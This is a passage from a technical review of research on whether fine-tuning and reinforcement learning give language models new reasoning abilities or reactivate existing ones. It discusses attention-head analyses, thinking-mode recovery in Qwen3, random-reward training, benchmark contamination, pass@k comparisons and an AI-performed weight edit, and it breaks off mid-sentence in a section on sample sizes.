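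Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved 0% of the problems. For k = 4, the classifier scored 21 for finding the relevant numbers and 8 for finding the root among them. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved 95% of the problems, and those scores rose to 88 and 93. Attention in the lower layers went to the k smallest numbers, and attention in the upper layers went to the answer.

This result does show a change after fine-tuning, and Hou and colleagues also tested whether the attention affected accuracy. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank lowered accuracy considerably, while removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions barely lowered it. But the researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each k, so each model needed a procedure for only one k. The models gained a new but narrow ability, and a one-step tree over 16 numbers is far from solving a competition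 problem.

On a task with logical rules written in English, the tree was less closely connected to the answer. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B answered every test question correctly, but with 24 statements in the prompt, the score for identifying the relevant statements from its attention was only 17. The model could answer correctly even when its averaged attention gave little sign of which statements it had used.

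In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models write out their reasoning, then a final answer that explains the solution again. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly the answer tokens attended to the reasoning. They called the top heads, mostly in the middle layers, reasoning-focus heads.

In many examples, the attention of these heads forms a diagonal line because they attend to the reasoning in order, from beginning to end, as the model writes the answer. The line often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which tend to follow a finished solution. One head also helped to explain an error in which the model had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24 but dropped the −24 after writing "C is 0". At that point, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and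 can be ignored, which suggests the model had confused the two terms.

A head that helps the model copy should also produce a diagonal. The final answer repeats the solution in much the same order, so a head that finds the next passage to restate would move through the reasoning in that order too. The overlap with known induction heads was small, but the concept-level induction heads that Feucht and colleagues described copy phrases by meaning and could produce the same pattern. Copying the conclusion into the answer is useful, but it happens after the reasoning is finished.

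Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reasoning influences the answer. They used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. Replacing the model's internal state at the decisive reasoning token with the state from the other question moved the prediction up to about halfway to the other answer. But they replaced the whole residual stream at that token, not the reasoning-focus heads, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads carry the influence. They also didn't examine the models before distillation, so the heads may have existed before the reasoning training.

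### Heads that look where people look

An attention head can produce a map in which attention moves from the premises to an intermediate result and then to the conclusion, yet contribute nothing to the answer. Such a map is persuasive because it matches the steps a person would take, but it doesn't show that the model takes them. The evidence is even weaker when a researcher picks the clearest examples from a thousand heads or more, since some maps will fit almost any plausible account.

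Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of resemblance directly in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, using 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. The researchers had recordings of brain activity and eye movements from people solving the same puzzles. They compared each head's outputs with the brain recordings and separately estimated how much each head contributed to the right answer.

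How much a head contributed to the answer was almost unrelated to how well it matched the brain recordings. The rank correlation averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.08 in any model. Removing the heads that contributed most lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Removing the heads that best matched the brain recordings lowered it by at most 12.8 points more than removing random heads, and that required removing almost twice as many heads.

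One group of heads, which the researchers call novelty heads, attends to the symbol that differs from the others, such as the B in AAABAAA. People look there too, and these heads' attention correlated with human gaze in all 17 models. But removing them generally lowered accuracy less than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Nearly half of all heads in the 17 models fit the novelty profile, so it would be easy to find a head whose attention resembles human gaze.

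In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol is also the answer, so attention to it looks especially like problem-solving. Pinier and colleagues found that in those patterns, the heads that contributed to the answer also attended to the odd symbol. Attention to that symbol therefore could not distinguish heads that contributed from heads that did not.

The researchers also followed a fixed set of novelty-like heads through the public pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The heads' attention gradually came to resemble its final profile. Other measures of their contribution also increased but stayed below the thresholds the researchers had set for a clear role. At the end of training, removing the 32 heads that best fit the profile lowered accuracy on the puzzles only from 42.5% to 39.5%. Someone comparing attention maps from early and late in training would have seen a recognisably human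 strategy develop in heads that contributed little to the model's accuracy.

The study covers only eight patterns and one measure of brain activity. It used zero ablation and random controls that were not matched by layer, and other heads may have compensated for the ablated ones. The novelty heads could also matter for other tasks, although the researchers tested eight other tasks in Llama-3.1-70B and found that the heads played no substantial role in any.

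Researchers can avoid relying on resemblance by choosing heads for their effects first and interpreting them afterwards. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a task in which a model must infer a rule from examples. The researchers identified three types of head by changing the heads' outputs and checking whether the model's answers changed as predicted. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any type quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, while in the control condition it reached zero only after almost all the heads were removed. This is much better evidence that particular heads carry out steps of a procedure, but the model already had the ability being tested, and the experiment does not compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

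## New ability, or an old ability made easier to reach

When experiments show that a head matters more after fine-tuning, training may have given the head a new function or only switched on one it already had. In either case, the base model fails at the task, the fine-tuned model succeeds, and disabling the head undoes part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues studied a case where the two explanations are easier to separate, because the base model has a setting that turns the existing ability on.

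### Training with the thinking mode off

In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes a long solution between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. In no-thinking mode, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them. The two modes use the same weights, and their prompts differ only by this empty thinking block, which is four tokens long.

Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO in no-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) model's AIME score rose to 0.43, still far below the 0.74 of its original thinking mode. To see whether the model had moved towards that mode, they ran it on fixed texts and compared its average internal state halfway through the network. Let v be the difference between the base model's states with the thinking and the no-thinking prompt, and δ the change that training caused with the no-thinking prompt. The shift towards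 thinking mode is

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

A value of 0 means no movement along v, and 1 means movement as large as the full difference between the modes. The 8B model reached 0.56. It also moved about as far at right angles to v, so the thinking direction does not account for all of the change.

This resemblance does not establish where the accuracy came from, since a new problem-solving method might also produce longer texts and similar internal states. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the model's weights, activations and attention heads.

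### Scaling the weight change

If W₀ is the base model's weights and ΔW is the change from training, W₀ + 2ΔW contains the same change at twice the size. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of c in W₀ + cΔW without further training, and still ran the model in no-thinking mode.

| Scaling factor c | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Answers with a closing marker | Answers within the length limit |
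|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 7,700 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 24,700 | 54% | 59% |

The scaled models began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block and the reward did not depend on the marker. The base model never wrote it in 1,260 no-thinking answers. When the scaled models wrote it, they did so exactly once per answer, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. It is hard to see why a newly learned way of doing mathematics would produce this marker, let alone in nearly the same place.

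Accuracy never passed the thinking mode's 0.74, which fits the idea that the update leads back to the old mode. This is weaker evidence than the marker, because at c = 3 almost a fifth of the answers hit the length limit, and an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong. A longer limit might have given a higher score.

### Exchanging part of the activations

Zhu and colleagues next exchanged a small part of the internal state between the base and the trained 8B model. At each layer they picked eight directions, out of 4,096, that best separate the two modes. They found these directions using only the base model and training prompts. While one model wrote an answer, the other processed the same tokens, and at every position in all but the last layer they made the replacement

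h ← h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where h is the writing model's state, h′ is the other model's state and the columns of Q are the eight directions. Everything outside those directions stayed the same.

Each condition used two answers per problem, 180 in total. In this sample the base model got 34 right and the trained model 74, a gain of 40. When the trained model received the base model's values in the eight directions, it got 44 right, so the exchange removed 75% of the gain. As a control, the same exchange in the eight directions along which the base model's activations vary most removed 22%. Exchanging values in eight random directions removed none of the gain.

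In the reverse exchange, giving the base model the trained model's values raised its score from 34 to 54 out of 180, half of the gain from training. The control directions raised it to 44. The ten-answer difference could be chance, so the reverse exchange is less convincing than the removal, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main comparison.

Most of the gain therefore depends on the part of the state that distinguishes the modes. The exchange does not show that this part of the gain comes entirely from old ability, because a new skill might work only when the model is in a state close to thinking mode. Nor does it show that the remaining quarter comes from new ability.

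### Cutting attention to the empty block

The two prompts differ only in the empty block, and only attention moves information between positions, so the block can influence the answer only through heads that attend to it. Zhu and colleagues tested these heads with attention knockout, which removes a connection instead of a whole head. Before the softmax, it sets the scores from the answer tokens to the block's tokens to an extremely negative number. The block's weights become zero, and the others grow until they sum to 1 again. For example, if a head gave 0.25 of its attention to the block, 0.45 to one word and 0.30 to another, the two words would then get 0.60 and 0.40. The head keeps its other connections, which ablation would also have removed.

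The table shows the effect on the base 8B model. The last column is the share of the KL divergence between the two modes' next-token predictions that the knockout removed.

| Heads in which the connection was cut | Shift towards thinking mode (α) | Prediction difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 89% |
| The 5% that attend most to the block | 0.78 | 72% |
| The 1% that attend most to the block | 0.59 | 53% |
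| A random 5% | 0.03 | 3% |

A few heads therefore account for most of the effect that keeps the model in no-thinking mode. The random control mainly confirms that attention to the block is concentrated. About 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, so cutting the connection in random heads removes almost nothing. The 72% is also a share of a small difference. The measure excludes the first token, and after that token the two modes' predictions differed by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token on the recorded no-thinking answers the researchers used.

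Copying the output of L18H19 (head 19 of layer 18) into the base model reproduced 44% of the shift from RL, and the figure was the same on 60 texts that were not used to choose the head. L18H19 gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block, more than all but one other head in the model. In each of the three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the block. If three heads were picked at random, an average of 0.1 would be in that group.

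But 44% is not a share of a fixed total, because the effects of all the heads tested sum to 250% in the 8B model and −40% in the smallest one. Zhu and colleagues measured these effects on activations while the model read recorded text, so the experiment doesn't show how many more problems the base model would solve with this head replaced.

Zhu and colleagues also traced where the shift enters the residual stream. More than 99% of it came from the base model's output weights acting on changed inputs, rather than from what training had added to those weights. They caution against treating this as strong evidence of reuse, because any small update that spreads through a large network would give a similar figure, whether the resulting computation is old or new.

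### Why rewarding right answers favours thinking

The reward checks only the final answer, yet the model drifts towards thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers from the base model to each of 256 training questions and measured how much higher each answer's probability under that model was with the thinking prompt than with the no-thinking prompt. Among answers to the same question, this difference was slightly larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. GRPO makes correct answers more probable, so it also makes the model's answers more like those it gives in thinking mode.

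They then took a single GRPO training step on these answers, which raised α by 0.0075. When they shuffled the training weights among the answers in each group, α fell by 0.0022. If each of the 67 steps in the real training had added 0.0075, the total would be 0.50, close to the 0.56 they observed. Later steps may not have the same effect as the first, though.

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar found the same effect on 120 competition problems with three hybrid models, one from outside the Qwen family. They trained the models in no-thinking mode with GRPO, SFT or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Adding the thinking direction to the base model's state, without any training, produced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain. Subtracting the shift from trained models removed 42% to 79% of their gain, including about half for GRPO.

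General damage from the intervention doesn't explain this loss. Two models had drifted away from thinking mode during training and become less accurate, and reversing their drift made them more accurate. When Liu and Honavar pushed the best GRPO version of Qwen3-8B further along the thinking direction, its accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.553, almost exactly the base model's score in thinking mode. They do not call the rest of the gain new ability, because a single direction may not capture all of the old ability.

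Both studies used only hybrid models, which their developers had already trained to have a complete thinking mode. The studies show that GRPO in the other mode largely recovered the thinking mode. They can't show whether the earlier training created that mode's abilities or brought out ones the pretrained model already had.

### Wrappers around existing abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to abilities the model learned in pretraining. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1.

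The models learned this shortcut. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a. Jain and colleagues also examined a toy model with weights compiled from a program, which makes its attention easy to read. After being fine-tuned with a small learning rate to count b, the model still attended to a. Its attention changed only when they used a larger learning rate and removed the shortcut from the data.

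A more realistic test used a model trained on children's stories and then fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After 30 steps of training on twists again, the share rose to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The fine-tuned model relearned faster because it still had the ability to write twists.

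These experiments give stronger evidence about whether fine-tuning removes old abilities than about whether it adds new ones. The letter-counting models were also tiny, and the shortcut was deliberate. But the experiments show how a model can acquire a new behaviour with hardly any new computation.

### Mechanisms in the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences of a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each category, they found a vector that makes the base model produce that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the solution, and whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, a classifier on the reasoning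 model's state selected a category and the corresponding vector steered the base model towards that kind of step.

For four models trained with RL, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. On GSM8K word problems, the largest base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new steps. *Thinking Sparks!* also found that distillation and SFT added more lasting heads than GRPO did.

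In controls on two of the RL pairs, steering with a randomly chosen category reduced the recovery to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse, so the vectors matter. But the hybrid also uses the trained model at every token, so the base model does not reason well by itself. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving a problem, and in this experiment that knowledge comes from training. The low recovery for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find the right vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

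### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked how small a training update could be. Their version of LoRA trains only a few shared numbers that recombine the main directions already present in each weight matrix. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while training 13 with SFT raised it to 83%.

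A general procedure for word problems is unlikely to fit into a 26-byte update, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. But a tiny update could in principle connect existing parts to give the model a new ability, so the update's size doesn't prove that the ability was already there.

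The gain on GSM8K also depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues cite a score of 88.2% that other researchers measured for the same untrained model, and 13 numbers trained on harder mathematics raised that to only 91.8%. Differences in prompts or grading may account for much of the original 15-point gain. Scores on the harder AMC competition problems improved more, from 30.0% to 54.5%. The method worked less well on Llama, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

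### Choosing a strategy and improving it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) take a position between the reuse of old abilities and the invention of new ones. They used SFT to teach a small Qwen model arithmetic with relabelled numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others the unknown starting number. The example solutions worked forwards through the steps, backwards from the end, or sometimes one way and sometimes the other.

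All the models then practised longer problems with GRPO. Those that had seen only the forwards method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had seen only the backwards method at about 50%. Models that had seen both reached at least 95%, mainly because RL taught them which method suits which problem. The models also became better at carrying out a method over six to nine steps, having been trained with SFT on problems with two to five steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge from RL.

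Longer, more reliable chains of familiar steps may count as a new ability if "new" means that the base model never solved such problems, but not if it means that the base model had no part of the procedure.

### Problems the base model never solved

Others argue that RL can take a model beyond anything its base could do. In *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, prolonged RL extended what a model could do on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles with shapes made of letters. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, point out that such results come from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned.

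The researchers designed a cleaner test around Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the factories and new puzzles, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. After 12,800 failures and no successes, an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000 is unlikely.

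Ordinary GRPO didn't help because every answer earned zero reward, which left the model with nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

Easier access to an old ability explains this result much less well than it explains the AIME results. The flat phase alone took about 350,000 attempts, while the plot twists came back after a few training steps. But the base model may have already had the separate skills it needed, such as matching patterns and tracking a program's state, and learned only to combine them in the new language. Sun and colleagues found that practice on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles also led to success, while practice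 on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not. Success on a harder family stayed at zero even with partial credit.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) obtained a similar result on a graph-search task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Several more elaborate RL methods failed when the base model never produced a correct answer, but adding easier examples to the training set eventually let the model solve the hard task. A model may therefore fail to improve under RL because it lacks useful rewards, rather than because of a fixed limit on what it can learn.

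*AuXSpec* (2026) compares an SFT model with its RL-trained successor at translating descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications. Each model had up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems. Both models solved 256 of the problems, only the RL model solved another 33, and only the SFT model solved 1. With 256 attempts, the SFT model still solved fewer problems than the RL model did with 8. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve. More attempts might have narrowed it further.

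### What would separate the two explanations

Researchers can't test the base model with every prompt, mode and number of samples before they call an ability new, but they can test the ones most likely to reveal it.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts a problem as "newly solved" if the RL model gets it right at least once in 256 attempts and the base model never does. This count can be misleading when the base model succeeds only rarely. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. In those cases, training that raises its success rate to one in ten would almost always make the problem count as "newly solved", even though the base model could already solve it occasionally.

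Even many samples can understate a base model's ability if they all come from the wrong mode. Someone who sampled Qwen3-8B only in no-thinking mode could credit GRPO with the ability to solve problems that the model already solved in thinking mode. A fair comparison gives the base model its best mode, worked examples in the prompt and, where possible, the kind of steering that Liu and Honavar used. Relearning speed is another useful check. If a base model needs far less training than a comparable model that never had the ability, as with the plot twists, it probably already had much of the ability.

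An attention head that looks new when researchers compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on one prompt may behave the same way when the base model runs in another mode. Researchers can check by comparing the head's attention pattern and output in the fine-tuned model with those in each of the base model's modes. If they match in one mode, training probably changed when the head behaves this way rather than what it can do.

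## Behavioural tests for a claim of learned reasoning

Comparing attention heads cannot show whether a higher test score reflects reasoning. The score may have risen because the model memorised the problems, learned a shortcut, started using an ability it already had, or got better at finishing its answers. Each of these would affect the model's answers in a way that learned reasoning would not, so researchers can test for it without looking inside the model.

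### Altered problems

A model that has memorised an answer should fail when the problem changes. Researchers first tested for this by changing the numbers. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, turned GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a later benchmark that changes the numbers at six levels.

Changing only the numbers in a problem does not reveal whether a model applies a memorised method where it doesn't fit. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. The simple version can still be solved by the original method. The hard version differs from the original problem by only a few words, but the original method no longer works. Both versions have a new answer, so a model that repeats the old one is marked wrong.

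In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sat in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle seat speaks second in only a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

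The table shows percent accuracy for four of the 18 models tested, none newer than 2024.

| Model | Originals | Simple versions | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Scores drop on the hard versions partly because of memorisation and partly because these problems are harder even for someone who has memorised nothing. After reading a sample of 20 wrong answers, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorisation.

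The simple versions give clearer evidence when the public training problems are known. MetaMath-13B, an older model fine-tuned on mathematics, lost its apparent skill on training problems when the numbers changed. It solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple versions.

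In a fine-tuning study, the useful comparison is between the accuracy gain on the original problems and the gain on the simple versions. Suppose training raises accuracy on the original problems from 30% to 50%. If accuracy on the simple versions rises from 28% to 47%, the model has learned something about the method, but if it rises only to 30%, the model has mostly learned those particular problems. The same comparison works for the hard versions, since their extra difficulty affects the base model too.

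### Problems the model has already seen

Writing altered problems takes experts. It is easier to check whether the test was in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

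Contamination varies by benchmark. Given 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. *Thinking Sparks!* uses a smaller model from the same series and reports scores on MATH and AIME 2024, so some of those scores may partly reflect memorised problems.

The completion test can err in both directions. It can miss contamination if a model trained on a paraphrase or translation of a problem, which it would not reproduce word for word. It can also wrongly suggest contamination, because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama-3.1-8B, which is older than that exam, completed 10% of them exactly. A completion rate therefore means little without a second model or a newer set of problems for comparison.

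Generated problems avoid contamination. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these expressions using GRPO and a reward that increased as the answer got closer to the true value. On 300 held-out expressions, the trained model's average reward was higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. This is evidence that training improved the model's performance on unseen problems, though long arithmetic tests careful calculation more than the ability to find a method.

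### Random rewards

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the rewards being right. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards that tracked correctness, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Random rewards therefore produced about three quarters of the ordinary gain. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

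One proposed explanation is clipping, a step in GRPO. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, clipping cancels any push that would move it further but keeps those that move it back. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often. If it starts at 0.5, clipping returns it towards the range 0.4 to 0.6 from either side. If it starts at 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only return it from below, and on average it rises. Random rewards can therefore make a model more likely to write what it already tended to write.

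Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards helps. Shao and colleagues proposed that it strengthens a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which the model acquired in pretraining. Wu and colleagues argue that it helps the model retrieve memorised answers. On arithmetic problems they generated, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. But their comparison changes the type of problem as well as the contamination, so it does not isolate the effect of memory. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a third group found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are.

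A random-reward run is a useful control whichever explanation is right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such runs, in which the reward carries no information about correctness, to estimate how much ability is already accessible to a model. The same control would help in attention-head analysis. If a head changes as much under random rewards as under correct ones, its change cannot come from learning which solutions work. The head studies described earlier do not include this comparison.

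### Many attempts by the base model

A base model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will usually fail a test that allows one. The standard way to detect such abilities is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers estimate it by drawing n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

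C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six ways to choose two, and three of these do not include the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.5. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, pass@1 is 0.02, pass@50 is 0.64 and pass@256 is 0.99.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions this way in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models were ahead when k was small, but as k grew, the base models caught up and usually passed them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The Omni-MATH scores are for 821 other problems in the set.

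| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the chance of solving a problem at the first attempt, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. A separately trained RL version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

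When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six remaining hard problems that they could judge, and the RL model had one for four of six. Guessing is less likely to succeed in programming, because a program has to pass a set of tests, and the results there followed the same trend.

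The MATH-500 columns are weaker evidence than the others. Scores of 96% leave little room for a difference. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete the text of 21% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, so some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts may come from memorization.

The result is also specific to the training that Yue and colleagues examined. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k they tested, so the measure can detect when training expands what a model can do. RL seems to have done this on the Manufactoria puzzles.

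Pass@k also sets a demanding standard for counting an ability as new. We would not normally say that a person who solves a type of problem once in 256 tries knows how to solve it, and nobody could pick out the successful attempt without a way to check the answers. Training that makes success reliable supports the claim that the model became more reliable, but not the claim that it learned a procedure the base model lacked.

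### Length limits and answer formats

A comparison can also go wrong when only one model finishes its answers or writes them in the expected form. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of the Qwen base models, which had not been trained on it. Much of the apparent gain from RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it had without the template. A fair comparison tests each model in the format in which it does best.

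A model that fails to finish its answers can score far below its ability, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In a blog post titled *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported letting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra could read the weights in a Python session and test its edits on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but it could not train the model. It changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K.

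Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, took the edited model apart. The changed weights belong to 64 neurons in the MLP of layer 15 and 64 in that of layer 19, and the edit has the same simple form in both:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

W contains the weights with which the neurons write to the residual stream, and u is a unit vector. The edit multiplies the component of the neurons' output along u by −5 and leaves the rest unchanged. That component is 40% to 56% larger when the model is stuck repeating itself than when it finishes.

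The repetition was the main obstacle. In thinking mode, the unedited model reached the 32,768-token limit on 93% of MATH-500 answers, typically while repeating itself, and the edit reduced this to 33%. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. The unedited model scored 6.7%, and every answer it finished was correct. *Self-WSP* (2026), which let models propose edits to themselves, reports that almost every answer an edit made correct was one the original model had not finished.

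Syed also ran the unedited model with thinking switched off, and it scored 41.0% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GSM8K. Against that baseline, the MIT edit gained about 7 and 12 points instead of 40 and 53, although the sampling settings differed. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues has the same problem with the modes reversed, because its baseline had thinking switched off.

The edit's location mattered less than its small size suggests. When Syed trained 139,750 weights at random positions, slightly more than Astra had changed, the model's score rose from 15.4% to 43.4% with a 4,096-token limit. Location did matter when Syed trained only 1,398 weights, as the model scored 16.3% with random positions and 42.9% with the positions that had the largest gradients.

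The MIT researchers used Gemma 3 270M, another small model that rarely loops, as a control. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report. In Kundu's replication, the score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, which could be due to chance. An edit that taught a model to reason would work even if the model did not already loop.

There is some evidence that Astra's edit did more than stop the loops. With the full 32,768 tokens, the edited model scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, well above the thinking-off score, and Syed thinks the edit may improve the model's reasoning. A simpler possibility is that thinking mode was always better when the model finished its answer.

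Which kind of edit scores higher depends on the length limit. At 4,096 tokens, the Astra edit scored 6.7% and one of Syed's small gradient-based edits scored 39.5%. At 32,768 tokens, the Astra edit scored 52.1% and Syed's scored 45.7%. Researchers can calculate the score at each smaller limit from one set of long answers by counting only the answers that finished within that limit.

### How many problems a test needs

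Many head-removal experiments use too few problems to detect the effects they report. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 30 problems and an accuracy of 30%, that is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 14% to 46%.

In the removal experiment by Park and colleagues, one model's AIME score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. The number of problems needed to detect a fall of that size is

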